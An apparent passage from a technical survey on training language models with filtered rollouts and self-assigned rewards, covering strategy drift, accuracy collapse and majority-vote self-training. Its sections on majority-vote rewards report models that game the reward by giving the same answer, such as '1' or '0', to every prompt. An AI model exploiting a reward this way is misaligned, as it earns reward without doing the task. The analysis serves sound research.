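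Suppose a model solves 48 × 25 by splitting half of the time and by quartering the other half, always correctly, and that $N$ is 4. The first round produces an uneven mix of strategies, 3:1 or 4:0, 62.5 per cent of the time. The chance that all four samples use the same strategy is 12.5 per cent from an even mix, but $0.75^4+0.25^4$, or about 32 per cent, from a 3:1 mix. Once all the samples in a round use one strategy, the other can't come back, because the policy no longer samples it.

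As in the bandit models, let $p$ be the share of splitting and measure diversity by $p(1-p)$. (Twice this number is the chance that two rollouts use different strategies.) The share in the next round, $p'$, has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/N$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,[p'(1-p')]=p-p^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{N}=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\,p(1-p).$$

Expected diversity therefore shrinks by the same factor every round.

| Accepted samples per round | Expected diversity left after 10 rounds | Rounds until half is gone |
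|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 2.4 |
| 16 | 52% | 11 |
| 64 | 85% | 44 |
| 256 | 96% | 177 |

These figures are averages over many training runs, and individual runs differ from them. With 4 samples per round, about 93 per cent of runs have lost one of the two strategies entirely after 10 rounds.

When $N$ is small, chance can easily eliminate a method that is modestly better. If splitting succeeds 90 per cent of the time and quartering 80 per cent, an even start gives splitting an expected 52.9 per cent of the accepted samples, a gain of 2.9 points. The standard deviation from chance is 25 points with 4 samples and falls to 2.9 points only at about 290. If the success rates stay fixed, splitting eventually replaces quartering in 62 per cent of runs with $N=4$ and in more than 99.9 per cent with $N=64$.

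If a solution works on only one hard prompt, $N$ may be 1, and a complete refit then determines the outcome in the first round. Ten rounds of drift would hardly change a habit that the model uses on every prompt, because $N$ may then be in the thousands.

### Genetic drift in optimisation algorithms

The *estimation-of-distribution algorithm*, from evolutionary computation, is closely related to RAFT. It samples candidate solutions from a probability distribution, selects the best and refits the distribution to them. The distribution is usually far simpler than a language model, because each solution is a string of bits and each bit has an independent probability of being 1. Researchers study chance effects by tracking a *neutral* bit, which doesn't affect the score. They call the random movement of its probability toward 0 or 1 genetic drift.

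Doerr and Dufav (2022), in *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, cover a whole family of these algorithms with the update

$$p'=\gamma_0\,p+\sum_i\gamma_i\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of the bit in sample $i$ and the weights $\gamma_0,\gamma_1,\dots$ sum to 1. They prove that the expected value of $p(1-p)$ for a neutral bit shrinks by exactly $1-\sum_{i\ge1}\gamma_i^2$ per round. If $N$ samples have equal weights of $1/N$, this is the factor $1-1/N$ from above. A single sample with weight $a$ gives $1-a^2$, the result for linear reward-inaction when both strategies always succeed.

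Unequal weights speed up drift because the formula squares them. If one of eight samples gets half of the total weight and the other seven share the rest equally, diversity falls as fast as it would with 3.5 equally weighted samples.

Negative weights also add to drift, so training on failures doesn't stop drift in features unrelated to success. The compact genetic algorithm draws two samples and, wherever they differ, moves the bit's probability by $1/K$ toward the better sample's value. Its weights are $1/K$ and $-1/K$, so the factor is $1-2/K^2$. The better sample wins because of the bits that matter, but the algorithm also reinforces that sample's irrelevant bits. GRPO could do the same to a phrase that happens to appear only in a group's correct rollouts.

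How long drift takes depends on the sample size $N$ and the learning rate $\rho$. Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, analyse an update that moves the distribution a fraction $\rho$ of the way to the selected samples. A neutral bit, which has no effect on selection, effectively settles on one value after a number of rounds proportional to $N/\rho^2$. With a complete refit ($\rho=1$), that number is proportional to $N$. For 64 samples and $\rho=0.1$, their bound gives a probability of at least 96 per cent that the share of each value stays between 25 and 75 per cent for 50 rounds.

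Lowering the learning rate $\rho$ helps less than it seems to from the delay in drift alone. Cutting $\rho$ from 1 to 0.1 delays drift by a factor of 100, but the algorithm also needs about 10 times as many rounds to learn anything useful, so the net gain is a factor of 10. Drawing 10 times as many samples per round at the old rate gives the same gain.

Drift can severely slow a search. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, cite a benchmark on which the expected running time with small samples grows at least exponentially with the sample size, while an algorithm with large enough samples solves it efficiently. They see no good way to correct drift during a run, because it is hard to tell whether an update reflects the score or luck, and unclear how to repair the distribution afterwards. They instead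 stop each run before drift becomes likely, discard the learned distribution and restart with a larger sample size, for example twice as large.

In *Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift*, Florescu, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) describe the first problem they knew of on which strong drift makes an algorithm asymptotically faster. Their benchmark, Dynamic BinVal, puts the $n$ bits in a new random order of importance each round. The algorithm draws two samples, and the one with a 1 in the most important position where they differ wins. Only that bit affects the comparison, so the other differing bits move at random. If the steps are small enough to avoid drift, the running time is at least order $n^2$. With much larger steps, many bits drift to the wrong value, but the algorithm corrects them and finishes in nearly linear time.

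The correction works because the algorithm keeps every probability above a small floor, so a bit that has drifted to 0 is still sometimes sampled as 1. Plain filtering of a language model's rollouts doesn't guarantee this. The benchmark also has only one best solution, so the result shows that drift can speed up the search for a single answer, but it doesn't show that a policy can drift and still keep several. Florescu and colleagues don't claim that large steps are better in general.

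### Restarting and replaying

Developers can limit how much error builds up across rounds by choosing which weights each round starts from and which data it trains on. Restarting each round from the original model, as STaR does, removes the effects of earlier luck from the weights but not from the training data.

We can add a restart to the resampling model. Let $p_0$ be the original share of splitting, and suppose that training moves the model a fraction $\rho$ of the way from its starting point to the accepted samples:

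$$p'=(1-\rho)\,p_0+\rho\,\frac{X}{N},$$

where $X$ is the number of accepted samples that use splitting. With $\rho=0.5$, $N=4$ and an even start, the share can never fall below 25 per cent, and expected diversity settles at 92 per cent of its original value. Without the restart, the same update leaves 52 per cent after 10 rounds and eventually nothing.

The original model acts like the floor in the optimisation algorithms, but only if training leaves some of it intact. With $\rho=1$, a restart makes no difference, because the model copies the accepted samples wherever it started. Many passes over a small dataset would push a real model towards $\rho=1$. After each restart, the model also has to relearn everything it learned in earlier rounds.

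Replaying old successes slows drift in another way. Suppose that each round trains on all accepted samples so far, so that the new ones make up only $1/t$ of the data in round $t$. Each new sample then has a weight of $1/(Nt)$, and the expected share of diversity that survives forever is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{N t^2}\Big).$$

For $N=4$ this product is $2/\pi$, or 64 per cent, compared with zero when each round uses only its own samples. The early rounds still have a lasting influence, as in the Pólya urn. If all four samples in the first round use splitting, quartering is permanently lost. The old data also slow the policy's shift toward a strategy that really is better.

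Replay can increase drift if it reuses only a few successes. A solution that appears ten times in the training data counts with ten times the weight, and the sum of squared weights rises accordingly. (A later section covers schedules that change the weight of replayed successes during training.)

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, TRICE, that keeps a table with one correct solution per prompt. In each round the model makes a new attempt, which replaces the stored solution if it is correct. A hard prompt therefore stays in the training data after a single success. But if the model solves it 5 per cent of the time, the table holds the same solution for an average of 20 rounds, while the model keeps changing. Yao and colleagues suspect that such a slowly changing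 table doesn't suit training that depends on fresh samples.

### Easy prompts and flawed solutions

The accepted data also contain more samples from prompts that the model already solves often. If every prompt gets eight rollouts, a prompt that the model solves 90 per cent of the time contributes 7.2 accepted samples on average, while one that it solves 5 per cent of the time contributes 0.4. The next model then improves on the hard prompt mostly through what it learns from other prompts, and if that isn't much, the imbalance persists.

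Sample counts exaggerate this effect. In a model with one softmax score for success and one for failure, each accepted sample raises the success score in proportion to the current failure rate. The easy prompt supplies 18 times as many samples as the hard one, but they raise the success score only about twice as much in total. Most of the extra samples therefore do little for accuracy, but they can still teach the model to write all its solutions like those for easy prompts.

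Yao and colleagues attribute the tilt toward prompts with higher success rates to using a fixed number of rollouts per prompt. In their statistical account, the ideal update gives every prompt the same weight, whatever its success rate. Their method averages over each prompt's accepted samples and sets its number of rollouts based on its acceptance rate and the size of its gradients. They report that the method converges two to four times as fast as RAFT on mathematics problems.

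Researchers have found that the tilt toward easier prompts is especially severe in STaR, which always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling. A prompt that the model would solve in 40 per cent of sampled rollouts may then add nothing to the training data, because the one answer the model generates is wrong. When that answer is right, the data contain only one way of reaching it.

Correct answers with flawed reasoning carry over like any other accepted sample. Researchers in semantic parsing, which translates questions into executable programs, faced this problem before it arose in chain-of-thought training. They call a program *spurious* if it returns the right answer for the wrong reason.

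If a model works out the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question in some rollouts and guesses at random in the rest, some of the accepted samples will be lucky guesses. They make up 6 per cent of accepted samples on an easy question that the model works out 80 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent on a hard one that it works out 10 per cent of the time. This fits Koh and colleagues' finding that steering training toward harder problems led to more flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

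Whether the flaw spreads depends on whether the next round uses new questions or repeats the old ones. On new questions, guessing passes only a quarter of the time, so it becomes less common relative to sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning passes more often than that. If the questions repeat, the model can memorise the lucky solution, which then passes every time, and the filter no longer distinguishes it from a sound one.

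STaR's hints are another source of such errors, because a model that sees the correct answer in advance can simply state it at the end. Yao and colleagues report, without giving figures, that in preliminary experiments models given the answer often wrote faulty reasoning and still finished with the correct result.

### When accuracy itself collapses

In the resampling model, variety disappears but accuracy stays the same. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) reports a loss of accuracy on the training task itself. The experiments trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write programs for competition problems. A grader ran each program against tests and gave a binary reward. Training used REINFORCE without a baseline, with 16 rollouts per problem. If a failed program earns 0, this is the same update as one on-policy step of RAFT.

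In a single run of 200 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25 to 81 per cent within the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end. Lin then trained models in chains of ten 20-step campaigns, each continuing from the one before. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 at the end of the chain.

| Training | Final pass@1 (%) | 95% interval | Random seeds |
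|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8 | 5.2–18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2 | 14.1–28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7 | 15.7–25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0 | 0.0–28.1 | 3 |

The untrained model scored 25 per cent on a held-out test, so none of these chains ended, on average, above its starting point. The smaller model ended at 4.9 per cent with REINFORCE, 8.2 per cent with early stopping and 6.8 per cent with GRPO.

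Early stopping started each new campaign from the highest-scoring checkpoint of the previous one. It limited the new campaign to three more steps than the previous one had taken to reach that checkpoint, with a minimum limit of 8 and a maximum of 20. For the larger model, this nearly doubled the final score and reduced processor-hours per chain from 40 to about 22. Starting from the best checkpoint doesn't work reliably by itself. In chains of three fixed-length campaigns, it led to a final score of 0.4 per cent on Python problems, compared with 24.2 per cent for ordinary chaining.

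GRPO improved the final score, but scores still fell within each campaign. On average, pass@1 fell from a peak of 36.9 per cent to 20.4 per cent by the end of a campaign under GRPO, and from 34.3 to 16.6 per cent under REINFORCE, a loss of about 17 points in both cases. Lin concludes that GRPO mainly helps models carry their gains into the next campaign. In one GRPO chain with early stopping, the model scored 65 per cent in the seventh campaign and 33 to 34 per cent in the next two. In the tenth, it peaked at 35 per cent and ended at zero.

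Part of the 17-point drop may be noise. According to the paper's appendix, each score during training is the pass rate of 16 rollouts on one randomly chosen problem. The scores of 25 and 81 per cent in the long training run match 4 and 13 successes out of 16. The highest of 20 noisy scores will usually be above the last one, even if the model doesn't change. If the scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, the average gap is about 17 points. Noise could also explain why about 78 per cent of the typical drop under REINFORCE came in a single step, which Lin interprets as a sudden collapse.

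Other tests in the paper also depend heavily on single scores. Lin continued training for 20 steps from two checkpoints of the long run. The run from step 50, near the peak, ended at 81 per cent and the run from step 150, after the collapse, ended at zero, but their averages over the 20 steps were 27 and 24 per cent. After five campaigns of REINFORCE, the larger model scored 12.3 per cent on one held-out set and 41.5 per cent on another. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7 and 34.2 per cent on these sets, so the two were about equally hard for that model.

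Some of the damage is probably real. Four of the models that had gone through ten campaigns of REINFORCE scored between 0.9 and 18.1 per cent on the main test. Models trained with a KL penalty in longer campaigns of 50 steps ended all six at 10 per cent or less. Lin attributes this to a damaged reference model, because each campaign anchored the policy to the end state of the previous one. That can't explain the first campaign, which ended at 7 per cent with a constant penalty and at zero with a gradually increasing one.

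Lin argues that the collapse happens because training narrows the policy around brittle patterns that happen to earn reward, reduces the diversity of solutions and overwrites general programming ability. The experiments tracked only pass@1 during training and didn't measure entropy or the variety of correct programs, so they don't isolate this cause. Drift among equally good programs can't fully explain the collapse, because it leaves accuracy unchanged. Noisy updates from a few successes could lower accuracy, which is consistent with the formula in BroRL, and so could updates on one problem that damage performance on others.

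Lin's paper, a preprint by a single author at Meta, describes the training data in two incompatible ways, as five sets of 50 problems on different topics and as one pool of about 70,000 contest problems. This matters because Lin argues that the collapse happened on a fixed set of tasks. If the topics changed between campaigns, ordinary forgetting could explain some of the decline along a chain, though not a collapse within one campaign.

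## What changes when the model's own judgement supplies the reward?

In the loops described so far, an outside verifier supplied the reward, so a wrong answer to 48 × 25 earned nothing however often the model gave it. For many questions, nobody has an answer to check against, so developers sometimes base the reward on the model's own outputs instead. A mistake the model makes consistently can then earn a reward, and training reinforces it.

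The simplest way to derive a reward from the model's own judgement is a majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each prompt 32 times. They gave a reward of 1 to every rollout that ended in the most common answer and 0 to the rest. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) uses the same reward and is a common baseline in later work. Other methods reward confidence directly, for example by scoring a rollout higher when the model's next-token entropy was low. Others ask the model to grade its own solutions.

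### Where the term confirmation bias comes from

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers before they found it in language models. In semi-supervised learning, a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Pseudo-labelling uses the network's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled images. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels, and credit earlier work with identifying the problem.

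On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Arazo and colleagues' plain version of pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4 per cent with 4,000 true labels. Mixup, which makes the network less confident by training it on blends of two images and their labels, cut this to 7.2 per cent. With only 500 true labels, the error was 32.1 per cent even with mixup. A batch of 100 images then contained about one true label, so they set a minimum number of true labels for every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) adds that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels early in training affects how severe the bias becomes.

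Confirmation bias, in its original sense, comes from wrong labels, and true labels counteract it. Lock-in can happen even when a correct verifier supplies the reward. No labels are wrong in that case, so adding more true ones wouldn't fix it. A majority-vote reward can cause both problems at once.

### A wrong answer at 40 per cent

Suppose that a model gives one particular wrong answer in 40 per cent of its rollouts and the right answer in 35 per cent. The remaining 25 per cent are scattered over many other wrong answers. A verifier would reward the 35 per cent. A majority vote usually rewards the 40 per cent, and does so more reliably the more rollouts there are (with ties broken at random):

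| Rollouts per vote | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|
| 16 | 59% |
| 64 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

So extra rollouts, which protect against bad luck when the reward is correct, make the error more certain here.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use the same KL-regularised optimum for the update as with a verifier, but reward agreement with the majority instead of correctness. With the current policy as the reference, each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta=1$ and a wrong answer with a probability of 40 per cent wins the vote, its probability rises to 64 per cent and the right answer's falls from 35 to 21 per cent. The wrong answer then wins the next vote of 16 rollouts about 98 per cent of the time.

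But the right answer also has a 41 per cent chance of winning the first vote. If it wins, it rises to 59 per cent and would win the next vote about 94 per cent of the time. When the two answers are this close, luck in sampling can decide which one the model becomes certain of. Smaller updates spread the decision over many votes, which favours the answer that started ahead.

He et al. prove that if the same answer wins every vote, the policy converges to that answer, whether or not it is correct. The geometric rate they derive holds if each round reaches the optimum, but a real update goes only part of the way there. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a similar result for the model's most probable answer. In the limit He et al. describe, the rollouts that lead to the winning answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, as they do under exact filtering, so in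 theory the model loses its other answers but keeps its different ways of reaching the winning one.

To see whether training corrects errors or only amplifies preferences, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it started with, whether or not that answer was correct. In the other three, training changed whether its top answer was correct.

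### The same answer to every prompt

If prompts didn't influence one another, the model would settle on its most common answer to each. In real training, it can end up giving every prompt the same answer. Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems that it hadn't trained on. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on each set, and early progress closely matched training with true answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 per cent of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then fell. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text and the final answer 1.

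This can happen because a model that gives the same answer to everything always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward without solving anything. The drop in accuracy coincided with a jump in the self-assigned reward and in the KL divergence from the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clear example from science questions. In one rollout, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a rotating wheel after deriving the right formula. Both rollouts got the full reward because all the others ended in 0 too.

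He and colleagues tested how general this is by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five self-assigned rewards. Nearly all settings eventually lost accuracy, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. The kind of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the raw probability of a rollout led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Entropy-based rewards often made the model pad its text with repetition.

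Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Early stopping.* A validation set of 1 per cent of DAPO, with true answers, was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.
- *Fixed labels.* They took the majority votes from the starting model once and kept them. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Wrong votes stay wrong under this scheme, but answering 1 to everything no longer pays, because the model can't change the labels by changing its answers.
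- *Easier problems.* Training on the easiest third of DAPO showed no collapse in three passes over the data. Choosing problems by the size of the winning vote, which needs no true answers, worked as well as choosing them by accuracy.

Small training sets also help prevent collapse. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse with 30 competition problems. They suggest that the model's answers to so few problems soon agree, after which the model has nothing more to learn from the reward. With a larger set, the model keeps finding problems on which its answers disagree, and it can easily remove all the disagreement by giving the same answer to every prompt.

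### What majority voting does to pass@k

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied how majority-vote training affects diversity. They compared TTRL with their own method, EVOL-RL, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives results in per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
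|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 32.4 | 12.0 | 39.4 |
| Majority vote, on the same 30 problems | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| EVOL-RL, on the same 30 problems | 20.6 | 40.9 | 25.4 | 38.1 |
| Majority vote, on a large mathematics set | 12.1 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 37.6 |
| EVOL-RL, on a large mathematics set | 20.7 | 47.6 | 26.0 | 51.7 |

In the second row, the 4-billion-parameter model is fully locked in after training. Its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 16.7 per cent, or five problems out of 30, so it always solved those five and never solved the other 25. Before training, it had solved nearly ten of the 30 at least once in 16 attempts. But after the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the large set, its pass@16 on the following year's competition rose from 30.8 to 35.9 per cent.

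Entropy fell close to zero early in majority-vote training and stayed there. But low entropy isn't a dependable warning sign of collapse, because Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random text, which has high entropy, before its fixed answer.

EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but also rewards novelty. A second model turns each rollout's reasoning into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar two rollouts are. A rollout's novelty score $\tilde u$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is high when its reasoning differs from that of the others. Its reward is then

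$$r=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5\,\tilde u & \text{if it agrees with the majority,}\\ -1+0.5\,\tilde u & \text{if it doesn't.}\end{cases}$$

An entropy bonus and looser clipping for rollouts with positive advantages complete the method. Entropy still fell at first but later recovered.

Every rollout that agrees with the majority gets a higher reward than every rollout that doesn't. In the 40-to-35 example, an original and correct solution gets at most −0.5, while even the most repetitive solution with the wrong majority answer gets at least 0.5. The novelty reward can preserve different methods, but it can't overturn a wrong vote by itself. It also doesn't account for all of the gains. When Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller model on the 30 AIME problems without the novelty reward, pass@16 fell from 40.9 to 35.6 per cent. When they kept the novelty reward and removed only the entropy bonus,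 it fell to 31.4 per cent.

### Measuring the self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, propose three measures of what goes wrong. For $G$ rollouts, let $r_i$ be the reward that training uses, $r_i^*$ the reward that a verifier would give, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward based only on the policy's own rollouts. The first two measures are

$$\rho_{\text{noise}}=\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-r_i^*|,\qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}}=1-\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-\tilde r_i|.$$

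The first measure is the average error in the reward. In the example it is 0.75 when the wrong answer wins the vote, because 40 per cent of the rollouts wrongly get a reward of 1 and 35 per cent wrongly get 0. The second is how closely the reward follows the policy's own judgement, and for a plain majority vote it is always 1.

The third compares missing reward, $FN$, with excess reward, $FP$:

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}}=\frac{FN}{FP}-\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

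where $p_t$ is the share of correct rollouts. The last term is the ratio one would expect if errors hit correct and incorrect rollouts equally often. A negative value indicates too much reward for wrong answers. Yet the example gives 0.35/0.40 − 0.35/0.65, or about +0.34, and a lost majority vote on a single prompt can never give a negative value, because the winning wrong answer is at most as common as all wrong answers together. The drift toward excess reward that Tan and colleagues report for majority voting can therefore only show up when errors from many prompts are pooled, including prompts on which the vote was right.

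Their controlled experiment gives more direct evidence that this kind of error matters. They trained a small model on arithmetic, deliberately corrupting some of the true rewards. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

The proposed remedy, RLER, trains two models and takes the vote from both. It combines the winner-takes-all reward with a softer one equal to each answer's share of the vote, and trains on fewer of the majority's rollouts when confidence is low. At the end, it merges the two models into one. The strongest rival was *Co-rewarding* (2025), which also uses rephrased versions of each question. Its votes stayed accurate, while those of plain majority voting became much less accurate. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

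| Source of the reward | Accuracy (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model grades its solutions | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of the vote | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Verifier | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Tan and colleagues describe RLER as 6.2 per cent better than the best self-rewarding baseline and 3.6 per cent short of verified rewards. These are relative figures, equal to differences of 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. All the self-rewarding methods, including RLER, left pass@8 lower than in the untrained model. Low reward error on one prompt evidently doesn't guarantee good training, since the softer reward alone did worse than the majority vote even though it would roughly halve the error in the 40-to-35 example, to about 0.39.

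### When does self-reward work?

The right answer to a prompt wins the vote if it is more common among the rollouts than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. A right answer with a probability of 20 per cent will usually win a large vote if the wrong answers are scattered, but one with 35 per cent will usually lose to a single wrong answer with 40 per cent. Self-reward therefore suits a model whose most common answer is usually right.

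He and colleagues turned this into a test of the starting model. They trained seven models with majority voting and counted the steps until fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards were accurate. This took between 34 and 383 steps, and models that took longer also tended to gain more from training with true answers. Self-assessment can work better when checking is easier than solving. In a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value, He and colleagues' models improved steadily by checking their own expressions, although the checks became less accurate for a while.

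The condition is too strict when applied to each prompt separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that all prompts in a batch change the same parameters. With 64 to 128 prompts per batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that prompt. In one batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, but Wilson and colleagues estimate from the gradients that the update still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82 per cent of them.

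Random errors in the reward shrink the expected update but don't change its direction. If each 0/1 reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,r$. Subtracting the group average removes the constant, so the expected update is scaled by $1-2\varepsilon$. In the tests, randomly flipping up to 30 per cent of the rewards left the direction intact. When Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share by a common rule, targeting the longest correct and the shortest incorrect rollouts, the direction was lost. On five models, the errors from majority voting behaved like the random flips.

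This explains why majority voting can keep pace with a verifier early on, and it also fits the later collapse. Once the model starts to favour one final answer on every prompt, the errors on different prompts push the same way instead of cancelling. Wilson and colleagues found the agreement in direction at every checkpoint they examined, but training with true answers still ended ahead. They expect self-reward to fail on widely shared misconceptions, and on prompts repeated so often in training that their errors add up. The stability of very small training sets, which repeat every prompt many times, is compatible with that last warning, because a model can avoid collapse on 30 problems and still become certain of its wrong answers to 25 of them.

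## What have experiments on language models found?

When the verifier is correct, training only on successful rollouts can raise a language model's accuracy almost as much as GRPO does. This training also lowers entropy sooner than GRPO does, and the trained model often solves fewer problems than the original when both get many attempts at each problem. Experiments have established much less about how many different solutions to a problem survive training, because the usual measures don't count them.

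### What pass@k can and can't detect

For a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct output. Suppose two models each answer 48 × 25 correctly 90 per cent of the time. The first gets 50 per cent of its correct answers by splitting, 25 per cent by quartering and 25 per cent by rounding up. The second has lost the last two methods and only splits. The two models still have the same pass@k for every $k$.

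Pass@k falls when a model can no longer solve some prompts, as in the earlier example of a model that came to always solve one problem and never the other. For any given average accuracy, pass@k is highest when all prompts have the same success rate, because $1-(1-p)^k$ rises steeply at small $p$ and then flattens. So if training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k, success rates have become more uneven across prompts.

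Counting methods requires a different measure, such as the *collision probability* used by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. It is the probability that two independent outputs for the same prompt coincide:

$$C(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)^2.$$

The inverse of the collision probability is the number of equally likely options that would produce matches equally often. If we count methods instead of exact wordings, and only in correct answers, the first model has a collision probability of 0.375, equivalent to 2.7 equally likely methods, and the second has a collision probability of 1, equivalent to one method. Deciding which outputs use the same method is difficult. For computer programs, Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of the code, but a written solution to a mathematics problem has no ready-made structure to compare.

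Most researchers track entropy, which is easy to compute but also reflects variety in wording. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that entropy closely followed the diversity of a model's responses during training. But its correlation with average accuracy was weak on most of their benchmarks and strongly negative (−0.89) on a programming benchmark.

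### Filtering compared with GRPO

In 2022, before these experiments, users of OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 noticed that it kept giving nearly the same answer to questions with many reasonable answers. OpenAI had trained the model by imitation, partly on highly rated outputs of its own models, but many users blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback until this became known. In 2024, Havrilla and colleagues reported a more encouraging result on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning improved both accuracy and pass@96, while ordinary fine-tuning improved one at the expense of the other. Both cases involve older models, so they can't establish what the filter does in current ones.

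Xiong and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts with four rollouts per prompt. They tuned the batch sizes and learning rate separately for each algorithm, then measured accuracy over 16 attempts per problem on three benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
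|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT achieved 88 per cent of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ achieved 99 per cent. Since RAFT++ only adds the probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, most of RAFT's shortfall on this model came from how it reused old rollouts rather than from ignoring failures. On the Llama model, RAFT++ scored more than three points higher than the version of REINFORCE that also learns from failures.

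RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed around iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. In both models, entropy had dropped much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and the slowdown came once RAFT++'s entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped exploring. To test this, they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.28 on the Llama model. This kept entropy steadier, and the modified RAFT++ did better than the original late in training. The result supports their explanation, although a looser limit also changes which successful tokens the model learns from.

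The results therefore support filtering as a way to gain accuracy with little compute, but they also show that it narrows a policy sooner. How much this matters depends partly on the length of training, and RAFT++ may look like the better algorithm if a developer stops early. The final gap of 0.2 points on the Qwen model is too small to rank the two algorithms, because the comparison gives only one score for each and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. It also doesn't include pass@k, so it can't show whether the model trained with RAFT++ lost the ability to solve any problems that the starting model could occasionally solve.

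### Training only on successes or only on failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested rewarding correct rollouts and penalizing incorrect ones separately. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on correct rollouts, to make them more likely. They trained another only on incorrect rollouts, to make them less likely, so this copy had no correct solutions to imitate. Both copies trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, with 1,024 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt. The researchers then sampled 256 rollouts for every test problem.

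The table gives pass@k as a percentage. For each test, the middle row shows the smallest tested $k$ at which the model trained on successes scored lower than the untrained one.

| Test | k | Untrained | Successes only | Failures only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| | 4 | 83.7 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 85.6 |
| | 256 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 1 | 41.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
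| | 8 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 83.2 | 80.0 |
| | 256 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| | 16 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 28.4 |
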